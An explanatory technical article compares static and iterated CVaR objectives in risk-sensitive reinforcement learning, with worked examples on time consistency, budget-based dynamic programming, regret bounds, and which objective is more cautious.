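# Iterated CVaR and CVaR of the total return in risk-sensitive exploration

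## What do the two CVaR objectives measure?

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The usual aim is the highest average reward, but a high average doesn't rule out rare disasters. A treatment plan that cures most patients and kills a few may score better on average than one that kills nobody. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning therefore replaces the average with a score that gives bad outcomes more weight. A common choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. The designer picks the risk level α, which is above 0 and at most 1.

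A learner that makes a series of decisions can use CVaR in two ways. Static CVaR applies it once, to the total reward of a whole run. Iterated CVaR, also called nested CVaR, applies it at every step to the value of the rest of the run, working backwards from the end. In one small example, the same behaviour scores 9 out of 10 on static CVaR and 0 on iterated CVaR.

### Episodes, policies and returns

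The usual setting for both objectives is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode starts in a fixed state and lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner observes the current state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The number of states, S, and the number of actions, A, are finite. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, a trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards. The transition after the last reward doesn't affect the return, so when rewards are not random, the environment's randomness affects the return only through the first H − 1 transitions.

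The learner does not know the transition probabilities. It plays K episodes, counts how often each action led to each next state, and can change its policy between episodes.

Suppose an episode has three steps, with two random transitions between them, and the policy is fixed for now. The first transition leads to a warning state with probability 0.1. Otherwise the episode is safe and the return is 10. From the warning state, the second transition leads to catastrophe, with a return of 0, with probability 0.1. Otherwise the return is again 10. All reward arrives at the last step. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the average return is 9.9.

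### CVaR of one random outcome

Let X be a random outcome for which higher is better. To find its CVaR, line up the outcomes from worst to best and average the first α share of the probability. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write this as an integral:

CVaR(X) = (1/α) ∫ q(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to α.

Here q(β) is the β-quantile, the lowest value x for which X ≤ x has probability at least β. At α = 1, the integral covers every outcome and gives the mean. As α tends to 0, CVaR tends to the worst possible outcome.

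When many outcomes tie at the α-quantile, CVaR should count only enough of them to fill the worst α of the distribution, as the integral does. In the example at α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of the catastrophe, with probability 0.01, and episodes that return 10, with the remaining probability of 0.09. A popular shortcut is to average every outcome at or below the α-quantile. Here the 0.1-quantile is 10 and no outcome exceeds 10, so the shortcut gives the plain mean of 9.9. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that most definitions of the tail average agree for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has jumps.

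A second formula gives the same number without any sorting:

CVaR(X) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α }.

The term (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which X falls below a trial target b, or 0 if it does not. Raising b slightly adds that increase to the first term and subtracts the increase times P(X < b)/α through the second. The expression therefore increases as long as the chance of missing the target is below α, and the best b is the α-quantile. In the example, a target between 0 and 10 is missed only in a catastrophe, so the expected shortfall is 0.01b and the whole expression is b − 0.01b/0.1 = 0.9b, which rises to 9 at b = 10. Above 10, every episode falls short, so each further unit of target adds 1 and subtracts 10, which makes 9 the supremum.

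The formula is usually credited to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Their technique for choosing investment portfolios finds the quantile and optimises CVaR at the same time. The formula is useful in reinforcement learning because it turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation, which a learner can estimate from samples.

The third form, called the dual, describes CVaR as a mean under pessimistic probabilities:

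CVaR(X) = inf over ξ of E[ξX], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/α times its original value. At α = 0.1, each probability can grow at most tenfold. In the example, the weights that give the lowest mean raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.1 and lower the probability of a return of 10 from 0.99 to 0.9. The mean is then 9 again. Because ξ multiplies probabilities, an outcome with zero probability keeps zero probability however small α is.

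### A tail of the return, or a tail at every step

The static CVaR of a policy is the CVaR of its return. For the running example the work is already done, and in one line it reads:

static CVaR = (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 9.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott showed how to optimise this objective when the transition probabilities are known. They minimise costs, whereas most later papers maximise rewards, so their risk level corresponds to 1 − α. Their method adds one number to the state, the threshold beyond which further costs matter, which turns the problem into an ordinary decision process. The best action may therefore depend on what the learner has already received as well as on where it is. A plan that scored best at the start can also no longer score best when re-evaluated partway through.

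Iterated CVaR has no formula in terms of the return alone. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a recursion that starts after the last step, where there is nothing left to collect:

Vₕ₊₁(s) = 0 for h = H,

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + CVaR of Vₕ₊₁(s′), with s′ drawn from p(·|s,a),

Vₕ(s) = Qₕ(s, πₕ(s)).

Vₕ(s) is the value of being in state s at step h under the policy π, and Qₕ(s,a) is the value of taking action a there and then following π. When α = 1, the CVaR in the second line is a mean, and the recursion is the standard one for expected total reward. Replacing the third line with the maximum of Qₕ(s,a) over actions gives the best policy, which depends only on the current state and step. For three steps, the recursion expands to r₁ + CVaR(r₂ + CVaR(r₃)).

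In the running example, the calculation begins at the warning state, where the next outcome is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth is the catastrophe, so the warning state has value 0. At the start, the next state has value 0 with probability 0.1 (the warning state) and value 10 with probability 0.9. The worst tenth is now the warning state, so the iterated CVaR is 0. Nine out of ten visits to the warning state end well, but they don't affect this result because the recursion has already assigned that state a value of 0.

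The two objectives differ because, in their dual forms, static CVaR reweights whole trajectories once, while iterated CVaR reweights every transition. With static CVaR, the weight is capped at 1/α = 10, so the probability of catastrophe can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.1. Iterated CVaR applies the same cap to each transition separately. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use this to rewrite the iterated objective as a robust one, in which the learner maximises its average reward under the worst transition probabilities that are at most 1/α times the true ones. In the example, the chance of reaching the warning state and the chance of catastrophe from there both rise from 0.1 to 1, so the overall probability of catastrophe rises by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 1. Over H − 1 transitions the factor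 can grow to 1/α^(H−1), which is a billion at α = 0.1 and H = 10.

Static CVaR can also be computed one transition at a time, but the risk level then has to change from step to step. In a decomposition that Godbout and Durand review, if a next state's probability is multiplied by ξ, the risk level from that state on is αξ instead of α. In the example, one worst-case reweighting sends the learner to the warning state with certainty, which multiplies that state's probability by 10. The level there becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, and CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which for the warning state is 9. Reaching the warning state therefore uses all the pessimism allowed at the start, and later outcomes are simply averaged. Iterated CVaR instead resets the level to 0.1 at each step.

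The difference between the two objectives depends on α. In the running example, static CVaR is 10 × (1 − 0.01/α) for α ≥ 0.01, and iterated CVaR is 10 × (1 − 0.01/α²) for α ≥ 0.1. Each is 0 below its threshold.

| Risk level α | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

For any policy, both objectives equal the mean return at α = 1 and tend to the lowest return that the policy can produce as α tends to 0.

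In the table's example, iterated CVaR equals static CVaR at the stricter level α², because the safe branch carries no further risk. Du and colleagues show with a medical example that, in general, iterated CVaR over an episode of length H differs from static CVaR at level α^(H−1). The recursion applies CVaR at every state, including good ones, so outcomes far outside the worst α^(H−1) of returns can still affect the result. For the same reason, iterated CVaR is not the more cautious objective in every choice between actions.

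Static CVaR is easier to interpret than iterated CVaR because anyone with a record of past returns can estimate it by sorting them and averaging the worst tenth. The iterated value of 0 in the example is not the average return of the worst tenth of episodes.

Iterated CVaR comes from insurance. Hardy and Wirch (2004), in *The Iterated Cte*, proposed a way to turn any one-period risk measure into a multi-period one by backward iteration, and applied it to the conditional tail expectation, the actuaries' name for CVaR. Hardy's summary in the workshop report of Delbaen, Eisele and Hipp (2008), *Mini-Workshop*, compares ordinary CVaR with the more cautious iterated measure on a ten-year investment contract with a guaranteed minimum payout, for which the insurer must hold capital against the worst 5% of outcomes. In 10,000 simulations, an insurer that recalculated ordinary CVaR at each valuation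 date had a 4.5% chance of needing extra capital of more than 10% of the premium at some point. With the iterated measure the chance was below 0.2%, though Hardy called the cost in additional capital carried through the contract "very heavy".

### Regret and optimism

An insurer with a model of the market can compute either measure directly. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to experiment, and some of its early policies will be poor. Regret measures what this costs. Write J(π) for the score of policy π under the chosen objective, and πₖ for the policy that the learner plays in episode k. Then

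regret after K episodes = Σ [ max over π of J(π) − J(πₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

J(π) is the CVaR of the return under π for static CVaR, and V₁ at the initial state for iterated CVaR. If regret grows like √K, the average gap per episode shrinks like 1/√K, and the learner's policies approach the best one.

The choice of objective determines which route incurs regret. Suppose the learner in the running example has a second action at the start that gives a certain return of 8. At α = 0.1, the risky route scores 9 under static CVaR, so 100 episodes on the certain route incur a regret of 100, while the risky route incurs none. Under iterated CVaR, the risky route scores 0 and the certain route still scores 8, so 100 episodes on the risky route incur a regret of 800, while the certain route incurs none. These totals compare policies, so they do not depend on whether a catastrophe occurred.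 *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses a different quantity, the CVaR of the regret itself.

Regret bounds for both objectives first appeared in 2022, long after the objectives were introduced. Du and colleagues published bounds for iterated CVaR in June. In October, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) published the first bounds for static CVaR in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, as one case of a wider family of objectives that weight the quantiles of the return. Figures from different papers are not always in the same units. Du and colleagues let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as H, whereas Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, and Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*,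 scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1.

All of these papers rely on optimism. A learner that always plays the policy with the best estimated score can get stuck. If a good action goes badly the first few times, its estimate stays low, and the learner stops trying it and never collects the data that would correct the error. An optimistic learner adds an exploration bonus to each estimate, which shrinks as the action is tried more often. The bonus is just big enough that, with high probability, the inflated score of the best policy is no lower than its true score. The learner then plays the policy with the highest inflated score. If that policy is good, playing it adds little regret, and if it is bad, the new data lower its inflated score until another policy looks better. Optimism also gives a bound on regret. The highest inflated score is at least the true best score, so the regret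 of an episode is at most the inflated score of the policy played minus its true score, and that difference shrinks as the estimates improve.

In ICVaR-RM, the algorithm of Du and colleagues for iterated CVaR, the bonus is (H/α) × √(L/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithmic factor. The bonus halves when n quadruples. It is ten times larger at α = 0.1 than at α = 1, because CVaR divides a shortfall by α, which magnifies any error in estimating it. Before each episode, the algorithm runs the recursion backwards with its estimated probabilities, adds the bonus at every state and action, caps the result at H and picks the highest-scoring actions. For static CVaR, Wang and colleagues subtract the bonus from the estimated shortfall, which raises the estimated CVaR. Bastani and colleagues get the same effect without a separate bonus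 term by shifting some of the estimated transition probability of each rarely tried action to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward.

In every version, uncertainty about an action in a given state falls only when the learner reaches that state and tries the action. In the running example, even a learner that always takes the risky route reaches the warning state in only about one episode in ten.

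## Why can a plan that is best for total-return CVaR stop looking best halfway through?

The running example now has one more choice. In the warning state, the agent can continue as before, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or take an exit that yields 5 for certain. Everything else stays the same, including α = 0.1.

If the agent plans to continue, static CVaR is still 9. If it plans to exit, the return is 5 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. The exits make up exactly the worst tenth of episodes, so static CVaR is 5. Continuing therefore looks better from the start.

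If the agent reaches the warning state and applies CVaR again, at the same α, to the return it can still get, it chooses to exit. Catastrophe now has probability 0.1 and makes up the entire worst tenth, so continuing scores 0 and exiting scores 5. The agent had already allowed for reaching this state, but its choice changes because the worst tenth is now taken from a different set of episodes. The worst tenth of all episodes contains nine good endings for every catastrophe, while the worst tenth of episodes that reach the warning state contains only catastrophes.

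Iterated CVaR does not produce this reversal. The recursion gives the warning state the value of its better action, exiting, which is 5. The value of the start state is then the CVaR of a next-state value that is 5 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9, which is also 5. The agent plans from the start to exit if it reaches the warning state, and it does so when it gets there.

| Score at α = 0.1 | Continue | Exit |
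|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, at the start | 9 | 5 |
| CVaR reapplied in the warning state | 0 | 5 |
| Iterated CVaR, at the start | 0 | 5 |

The reversal can leave the agent worse off by its original standard. Suppose that at the start it could also choose another route with a guaranteed return of 8. It takes the risky route because it expects to continue, which would give a static CVaR of 9. But when the warning comes, it exits, so the policy it actually follows has a static CVaR of 5, less than the 8 it turned down.

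Gagne and Dayan (2021) use a decision tree of almost the same shape in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. At α = 0.1, a plan that includes a late gamble scores 0.7 at the start, and a safer plan scores 0. Once the agent reaches the gamble, the plan that includes it scores −2, and the safer plan still scores 0.

### Time consistency

Write ρₜ(X) for the score that the agent gives at step t to the return X, given what has happened so far. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, define time consistency for costs. For returns, the condition is:

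if ρₜ₊₁(X) ≥ ρₜ₊₁(Y) in every state that can occur at step t + 1, then ρₜ(X) ≥ ρₜ(Y).

Let X be the return with the exit and Y the return without it. In the warning state, X scores 5 and Y scores 0. In the safe branch, both score 10. X is therefore at least as good as Y in every state the agent can reach at the next step. But at the start X scores 5 and Y scores 9, so static CVaR violates the condition.

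Other risk measures can also reverse a preference partway through. Iancu and colleagues give an example with two successive up-or-down moves. The chance of "up" is the same for both moves, but the decision maker knows only that it is either 0.4 or 0.6. A cost of 100 arises if the two moves differ, and the score is the higher of the two possible expected costs. The score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 before the first move and 60 after it, whichever way it went. A certain cost of 50 is therefore worse than the gamble before the first move but better after it.

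Time consistency restricts the possible scores severely. As Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, set out, it is equivalent to the identity

ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)).

At step t + 1, the agent will know the number ρₜ₊₁(X). A second return that pays exactly this number has the same score as X in every state at step t + 1, so each is at least as good as the other. By the condition above, the two must also have the same score at step t. Applying this equality repeatedly breaks ρ₀ into a chain of one-step scores, each applied to the result of the next. This gives the theorem that Iancu and colleagues report from the earlier literature, that every time-consistent risk measure is a composition of one-step measures. Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*,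 use this structure to derive dual formulas for such measures.

Static CVaR fails the identity. Reapplying CVaR in the warning state gives the gamble a score of 0, and replacing the gamble with that score lowers the score that continuing has at the start from 9 to 0. Iterated CVaR satisfies the identity by construction, because it is defined by applying CVaR at level α at every step.

Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that even with a nested score, a policy that is optimal at the start need not stay optimal if the one-step measures ignore some improvements. CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail. Suppose the safe branch offered an extra action that returned 7 instead of 10. A policy that took it would still have an iterated CVaR of 5 at the start, because the warning state alone makes up the worst tenth. Once in the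 safe branch, the policy would no longer be optimal, because it could get 10 instead. Backward recursion avoids such policies because it picks the best action in every state, even those that don't affect the score at the start.

### The entropic exception

For one family of scores, applying the measure once to the total return and applying it step by step give the same number. The entropic risk measure, written for returns, is

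−(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)],

where γ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. The static and nested forms agree because the formula takes an ordinary average of exp(−γX), and an average of conditional averages is the overall average. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) adds that γ must not vary over time.

In the exit example, an agent with this score prefers to continue if γ is below (ln 9)/5 (about 0.44) and to exit if γ is above it. The threshold is the same at the start and in the warning state, so the agent's preference does not change when it reaches the warning state.

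Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that entropic risk measures, with the mean and the worst case as limits, are the only dynamic risk measures that meet three conditions. The measure must be time consistent, its score at the start must depend only on the probability distribution of the final outcome (law invariance), and it must penalise every loss that has positive probability. Their proof uses an infinite sequence of periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough.

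The entropic measure can rank plans differently when the units of reward change, so it cannot simply replace CVaR. Multiplying every return in the example by 100 lowers the threshold for γ by a factor of 100. With CVaR, doubling every return doubles the score, so the ranking stays the same. This scaling property is one of a standard set of requirements called coherence, and Kupper and Schachermayer find that only the mean and the worst case satisfy them within the entropic family. The mean is CVaR at α = 1, and the worst case is its limit as α tends to 0. For any α in between, static CVaR cannot be time consistent.

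The theorem doesn't rule out iterated CVaR because iterated CVaR is not law invariant. Suppose the first transition determines the outcome, making catastrophe certain with probability 0.01 and a return of 10 certain otherwise. The returns have the same distribution as under the plan to continue, but the iterated CVaR is now 9 instead of 0, because CVaR is applied to only one random transition. Beiglböck and colleagues regard this dependence on timing as legitimate. They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, under which two prospects with the same return distribution must have the same score only if they also reveal information in the same way. Under mild regularity conditions, the time-consistent measures that satisfy it are exactly the compositions of law-invariant one-step measures. A designer who wants time consistency and a CVaR-like attitude to risk at each step therefore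 has to accept that revealing information earlier can change a plan's score, even when the distribution of returns stays the same.

### Committing to a target and carrying a budget

A designer who prefers static CVaR can keep it and make the agent stick to its plan. The agent can do so with the method of Bäuerle and Ott, which adds one number to the state. The derivation starts from the shortfall formula for CVaR, with R for the return:

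best static CVaR = max over π and b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α }.

Choosing the policy and choosing the target b are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. The agent can fix b, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for that target, and then compare targets. Once b is fixed, the past affects the final shortfall only through the rewards collected so far. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives leaves the budget, which is the amount still needed to reach the target.

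Let Wₕ(s,b) be the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from state s at step h with budget b. The Bellman equations, in the form that Wang and colleagues use but with rewards that are not random, are

Wₕ₊₁(s,b) = b⁺ for h = H,

Wₕ(s,b) = min over a of E[Wₕ₊₁(s′, b − r(s,a))], with s′ drawn from p(·|s,a).

After the last step, any positive budget is a shortfall. Before that, actions add no shortfall and only move the agent to a new state and budget. Minimizing the mean shortfall is therefore an ordinary decision problem that backward recursion solves. The best static CVaR is then the maximum over b of b − W₁(s₁,b)/α, where s₁ is the initial state. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy can do better, even one that uses the entire history.

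In the exit example, no reward arrives before the last step, so the agent enters the warning state with its whole starting budget. With a budget of 10, continuing leaves a shortfall of 10 with probability 0.1 and none otherwise, an average of 1. Exiting always leaves a shortfall of 5, so the agent continues. It reaches the warning state with probability 0.1 and has no shortfall in the safe branch, so W₁ is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the score is 10 − 0.1/0.1 = 9.

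| Starting budget | Expected shortfall if it continues | Expected shortfall if it exits | Better action | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | Exit | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Exit | 5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | Continue | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3 | Continue | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Continue | 9 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | Continue | −9 |

The best starting budget is 10. The table also shows why the agent's preferred plan changes. If the agent reapplies CVaR in the warning state, it chooses a new target, and the best one from there is 5, which the exit meets exactly. An agent that commits keeps its old target and judges plans by the expected shortfall below that target. This criterion is time consistent because it is an expectation.

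The best action in a state can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose the target is 10 and the agent has collected 5 when the warning comes. Its remaining budget is 5, and exiting is now the better choice because the exit's reward covers that amount. A static-CVaR policy must therefore specify an action for every combination of state, step and budget, where the budget can be any real number. An optimal policy for iterated CVaR needs only the state and the step.

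In the recursion for W, the only cost comes at the end and is often zero. Two papers from 2026 address this practical drawback. In *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (2026), Kim and Min point out that at risk level α, roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes finish with no shortfall, so a sample-based agent learns little from them.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the signal over the episode. In the notation used here, a reward r received with budget b counts as

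b⁺ − (b − r)⁺,

which is the part of the reward that reduces the remaining gap. With a budget of 10, payments of 4 and then 8 count as 4 and 6. Over an episode these amounts add up to the starting budget minus the final shortfall, so maximising their expected total is the same as minimising the expected shortfall.

The change matters most in problems without a last step, where later rewards are discounted and the agent rescales its budget at each step to match. The original equations then have no reward term and no final condition, so a function that is zero everywhere satisfies them. Muni and colleagues show that no other bounded function does. An algorithm that works with bounded estimates can therefore converge to this uninformative solution. With the redistributed reward, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

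Kim and Min calculate the expected shortfall from two quantities, the probability g that the remaining return is at most the budget b, and the expected remaining return f, with returns above b counted as zero. The expected shortfall is bg − f. With a budget of 6 in the warning state, continuing has g = 0.1 and f = 0, for a shortfall of 0.6, while the exit has g = 1 and f = 5, for a shortfall of 1. At each step, f is the expected value of the next step's f plus the current reward times the next step's g, so every reward contributes as soon as it arrives. Their theorems cover only problems with a fixed number of steps and assume that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability, which isn't true of the toy example.

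### Why tracking the risk level fails

Instead of a budget, an agent could try to summarize the past with the risk level from the dual decomposition of static CVaR. This level changes from α to αξ when the pessimistic weights multiply a next state's probability by ξ. The idea is attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1, and one table of states and levels seemed to provide the best policy for every initial α. Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on it in 2015, and many later papers used the same approach.

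*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can give the wrong value and the wrong policy, however finely it divides the range of levels. The decomposition is correct for a policy that doesn't depend on the level, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why the error went unnoticed. The error arises when the algorithm looks for the best policy. The true problem is to choose a policy first and then find the worst weights for it. The algorithm instead finds the best action for each possible level and then minimises over the weights, so its choice of action can depend on them. Swapping the order can only raise the result.

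One change to the exit example is enough to produce the error. Let the safe branch return 8 instead of 10. If the agent continues in the warning state, the worst tenth of episodes now consists of catastrophes, with probability 0.01, and returns of 8, with probability 0.09. Static CVaR is 7.2. If the agent exits it is 5, so the right answer is 7.2. The algorithm instead considers every probability that the weights could give to the warning state, including these:

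| Reweighted probability of the warning state | Risk level there | Continue | Exit | Overall value with the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The minimum is 7.4, which no policy achieves. For an agent that continues, the first row has the worst weights, which give an overall value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The algorithm does not find this value because it switches to the exit at level 0.1. It may also return a bad policy. The two actions tie at level 0.2, and if the algorithm chooses the exit there, it reports 7.4 for a policy whose static CVaR is 5.

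In the last case, the agent exits in the warning state because its level there is 0.2. Those exits are the worst tenth of all returns, so the weights that give the true CVaR raise the probability of the warning state from 0.1 to 1. This requires a level of 1 there, but at that level the same policy continues. No set of levels is therefore consistent with both the policy and its true worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion's value for a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when a consistent set of levels exists. They find the same conflict in the counterexample of Hau and colleagues.

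That counterexample also rules out the hoped-for single policy for all risk levels. Initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there, so a policy that chooses actions using only the state and current level can't be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each risk level, as they say budget methods do.

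The budget method is less restricted than that advice suggests. Hau and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect the method, because it never swaps a maximum with a minimum. The method's recursion also doesn't contain α, which is used only to choose the starting budget. In the original exit example, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the best starting budget from 10 to 5, and the agent then plans to exit. The values of W are the same for both levels of α. Muni and colleagues rely on this to solve for all risk levels in one run.

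### Is inconsistency irrational?

Iancu and colleagues report that time inconsistency has long been criticized as "a staple of irrational behavior". The agent that turned down a guaranteed 8 and ended up with 5 is an example. Each of its choices makes sense on its own, but together they produce a policy it would have rejected at the start.

But that loss comes from switching plans, which an agent with a static objective doesn't have to do. Kupper and Schachermayer make a related point, citing Machina and others for the result that preferences which violate expected utility's independence axiom lead to inconsistency, at least when the agent doesn't update them adequately. Using a fixed target with a running budget is one way to update them.

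Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of applying CVaR in a small gridworld. An agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, an agent that commits to its initial static CVaR heads right from every square, even along the bottom row. An agent that reapplies CVaR at each step starts towards the right and turns back after it slips. An agent with iterated CVaR heads left from the start. In the bottom row, the committed agent takes risks "for the sake of its former self" that it would refuse if it had started there. The simulation doesn't show which behaviour people favour, and neither does Gagne and Dayan's analysis of 792 people's choices in a simpler two-stage task, because the three approaches gave equivalent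 results there.

Whether it is reasonable to commit to the original plan depends on whose outcomes the score measures. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 episodes of the exit example, and about 100 reach the warning state. If the agent continues from there, about 10 of those end in catastrophe. The worst 100 episodes average 9 if the agent continues and 5 if it exits, so an operator who cares about that average has a good reason to forbid the exit. A patient in the warning state has less reason to accept this rule, because that patient faces a 10% chance of catastrophe while the good results in the safe branch go to other people.

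Iterated CVaR favors the same choice as the patient, but it has drawbacks. Iancu and colleagues observe that a composed measure has no direct relation to the measure applied at each step, and managers they spoke to felt it could be "overly conservative". A static measure is easier to specify and to calibrate from data.

Shapiro and Li, writing in November 2026, instead keep a given policy and construct later risk measures under which it stays optimal. For each alternative, they consider only random outcomes in which the given policy does at least as well, and they require these outcomes to have positive probability. In the exit example, continuing beats exiting whenever no catastrophe follows. Under a measure restricted to those cases, exiting is 5 worse than continuing, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

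Shapiro and Li say that the resulting measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law invariant. The method can also support the opposite plan. If the given policy is to exit, the measure can count only the cases that end in catastrophe, which makes continuing look 5 worse than exiting. Because the later measures can be chosen so freely, time consistency doesn't determine whether the agent should continue or exit.

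## Is iterated CVaR always the more cautious objective?

Papers that study iterated CVaR often recommend it as the safer objective. Du and colleagues write that it "prefers actions which have smaller probabilities of getting into catastrophic states", while static CVaR favours actions that do better in general but can make catastrophe more likely. They suggest static CVaR for finance, where a bad outcome is costly but not fatal, and iterated CVaR for clinical treatment and unmanned helicopters. According to Deng and colleagues, static CVaR "may permit the agent to visit catastrophic states" if the risk to the total reward stays acceptable, whereas iterated CVaR keeps the agent out of them throughout the trajectory. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, make a milder claim about a wider family of recursive objectives,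 which they say tend to produce more conservative actions because the agent accounts for risk in every state and at every step. They cite Du and colleagues for a worked example.

The running example, without the exit, supports the claim. If the alternative to the risky route is a certain return of 5, a static-CVaR agent at α = 0.1 takes the route despite its 1% chance of catastrophe. An iterated-CVaR agent values the route at 0, so it chooses the certain return.

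But iterated CVaR is not always more cautious. An iterated-CVaR agent sometimes accepts a risk of catastrophe that a static-CVaR agent refuses, even with ordinary numbers.

### A danger on the better road

Suppose the CVaR level is α = 0.1 and a vehicle has a 0.1 probability of being diverted onto a slow road, where its return is 7.5. Otherwise it takes a fast road, where it either crashes, with probability 0.02 and a return of 0, or arrives safely, with a return of 10. The total probability of a crash is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%.

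The iterated calculation begins with the fast road. The worst tenth of outcomes there is made up of crashes (probability 0.02) and safe trips (probability 0.08), so the fast road has value (0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 10)/0.1 = 8. From the start, the next state is the slow road, with value 7.5, with probability 0.1, and the fast road with probability 0.9. The worst tenth is therefore the slow road, and iterated CVaR is 7.5.

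Static CVaR ranks whole trips instead. The worst tenth consists of all the crashes (probability 0.018) and some slow-road trips (probability 0.082), so its average is (0.018 × 0 + 0.082 × 7.5)/0.1 = 6.15.

If the alternative is a certain return of 7, the static-CVaR agent takes it, while the iterated-CVaR agent sets out despite a 1.8% chance of a crash.

The iterated calculation drops the crashes at its second stage. The first stage counts them, which makes the fast road's value 8 instead of its mean of 9.8. But 8 is still better than 7.5, so the fast road falls outside the worst tenth of next states, and the second stage discards it along with its crashes. The static calculation counts a crash among the worst trips whichever road it happened on.

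Some changes in how bad the crash is can therefore leave iterated CVaR unchanged. If the crash returns c instead of 0, the fast road has value 8 + 0.2c, which stays above 7.5 until c falls to −2.5. Static CVaR is 6.15 + 0.18c, so it falls whenever the crash gets worse.

| Return from a crash | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.15 | 7.5 |
| −2.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| −10 | 4.35 | 6 |
| −50 | −2.85 | −2 |
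| −92.5 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| −200 | −29.85 | −32 |

Iterated CVaR gives the lower score only when a crash returns less than −92.5, a loss more than nine times the size of a safe trip's return. So with the same two roads and the same probabilities, either objective can be the more cautious one, depending on the return from a crash.

### What each objective can make more likely

The dual forms explain why neither objective is always more cautious. The pessimistic distribution for static CVaR can make a trajectory at most 1/α times as likely as it really is, while the one for iterated CVaR can make it up to 1/α^(H−1) times as likely.

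That larger maximum does not make iterated CVaR more pessimistic in every case. It can be reached only by multiplying capped steps, and no single transition can become more than 1/α times as likely. Static CVaR has no separate cap for transitions, so it can concentrate its pessimism on one late event, as in the two-road example, if the whole trajectory stays within the limit.

| Trip | True probability | Worst distribution for static CVaR | Worst distribution for iterated CVaR |
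|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the fast road | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Slow road | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Safe trip on the fast road | 0.882 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return | 9.57 | 6.15 | 7.5 |

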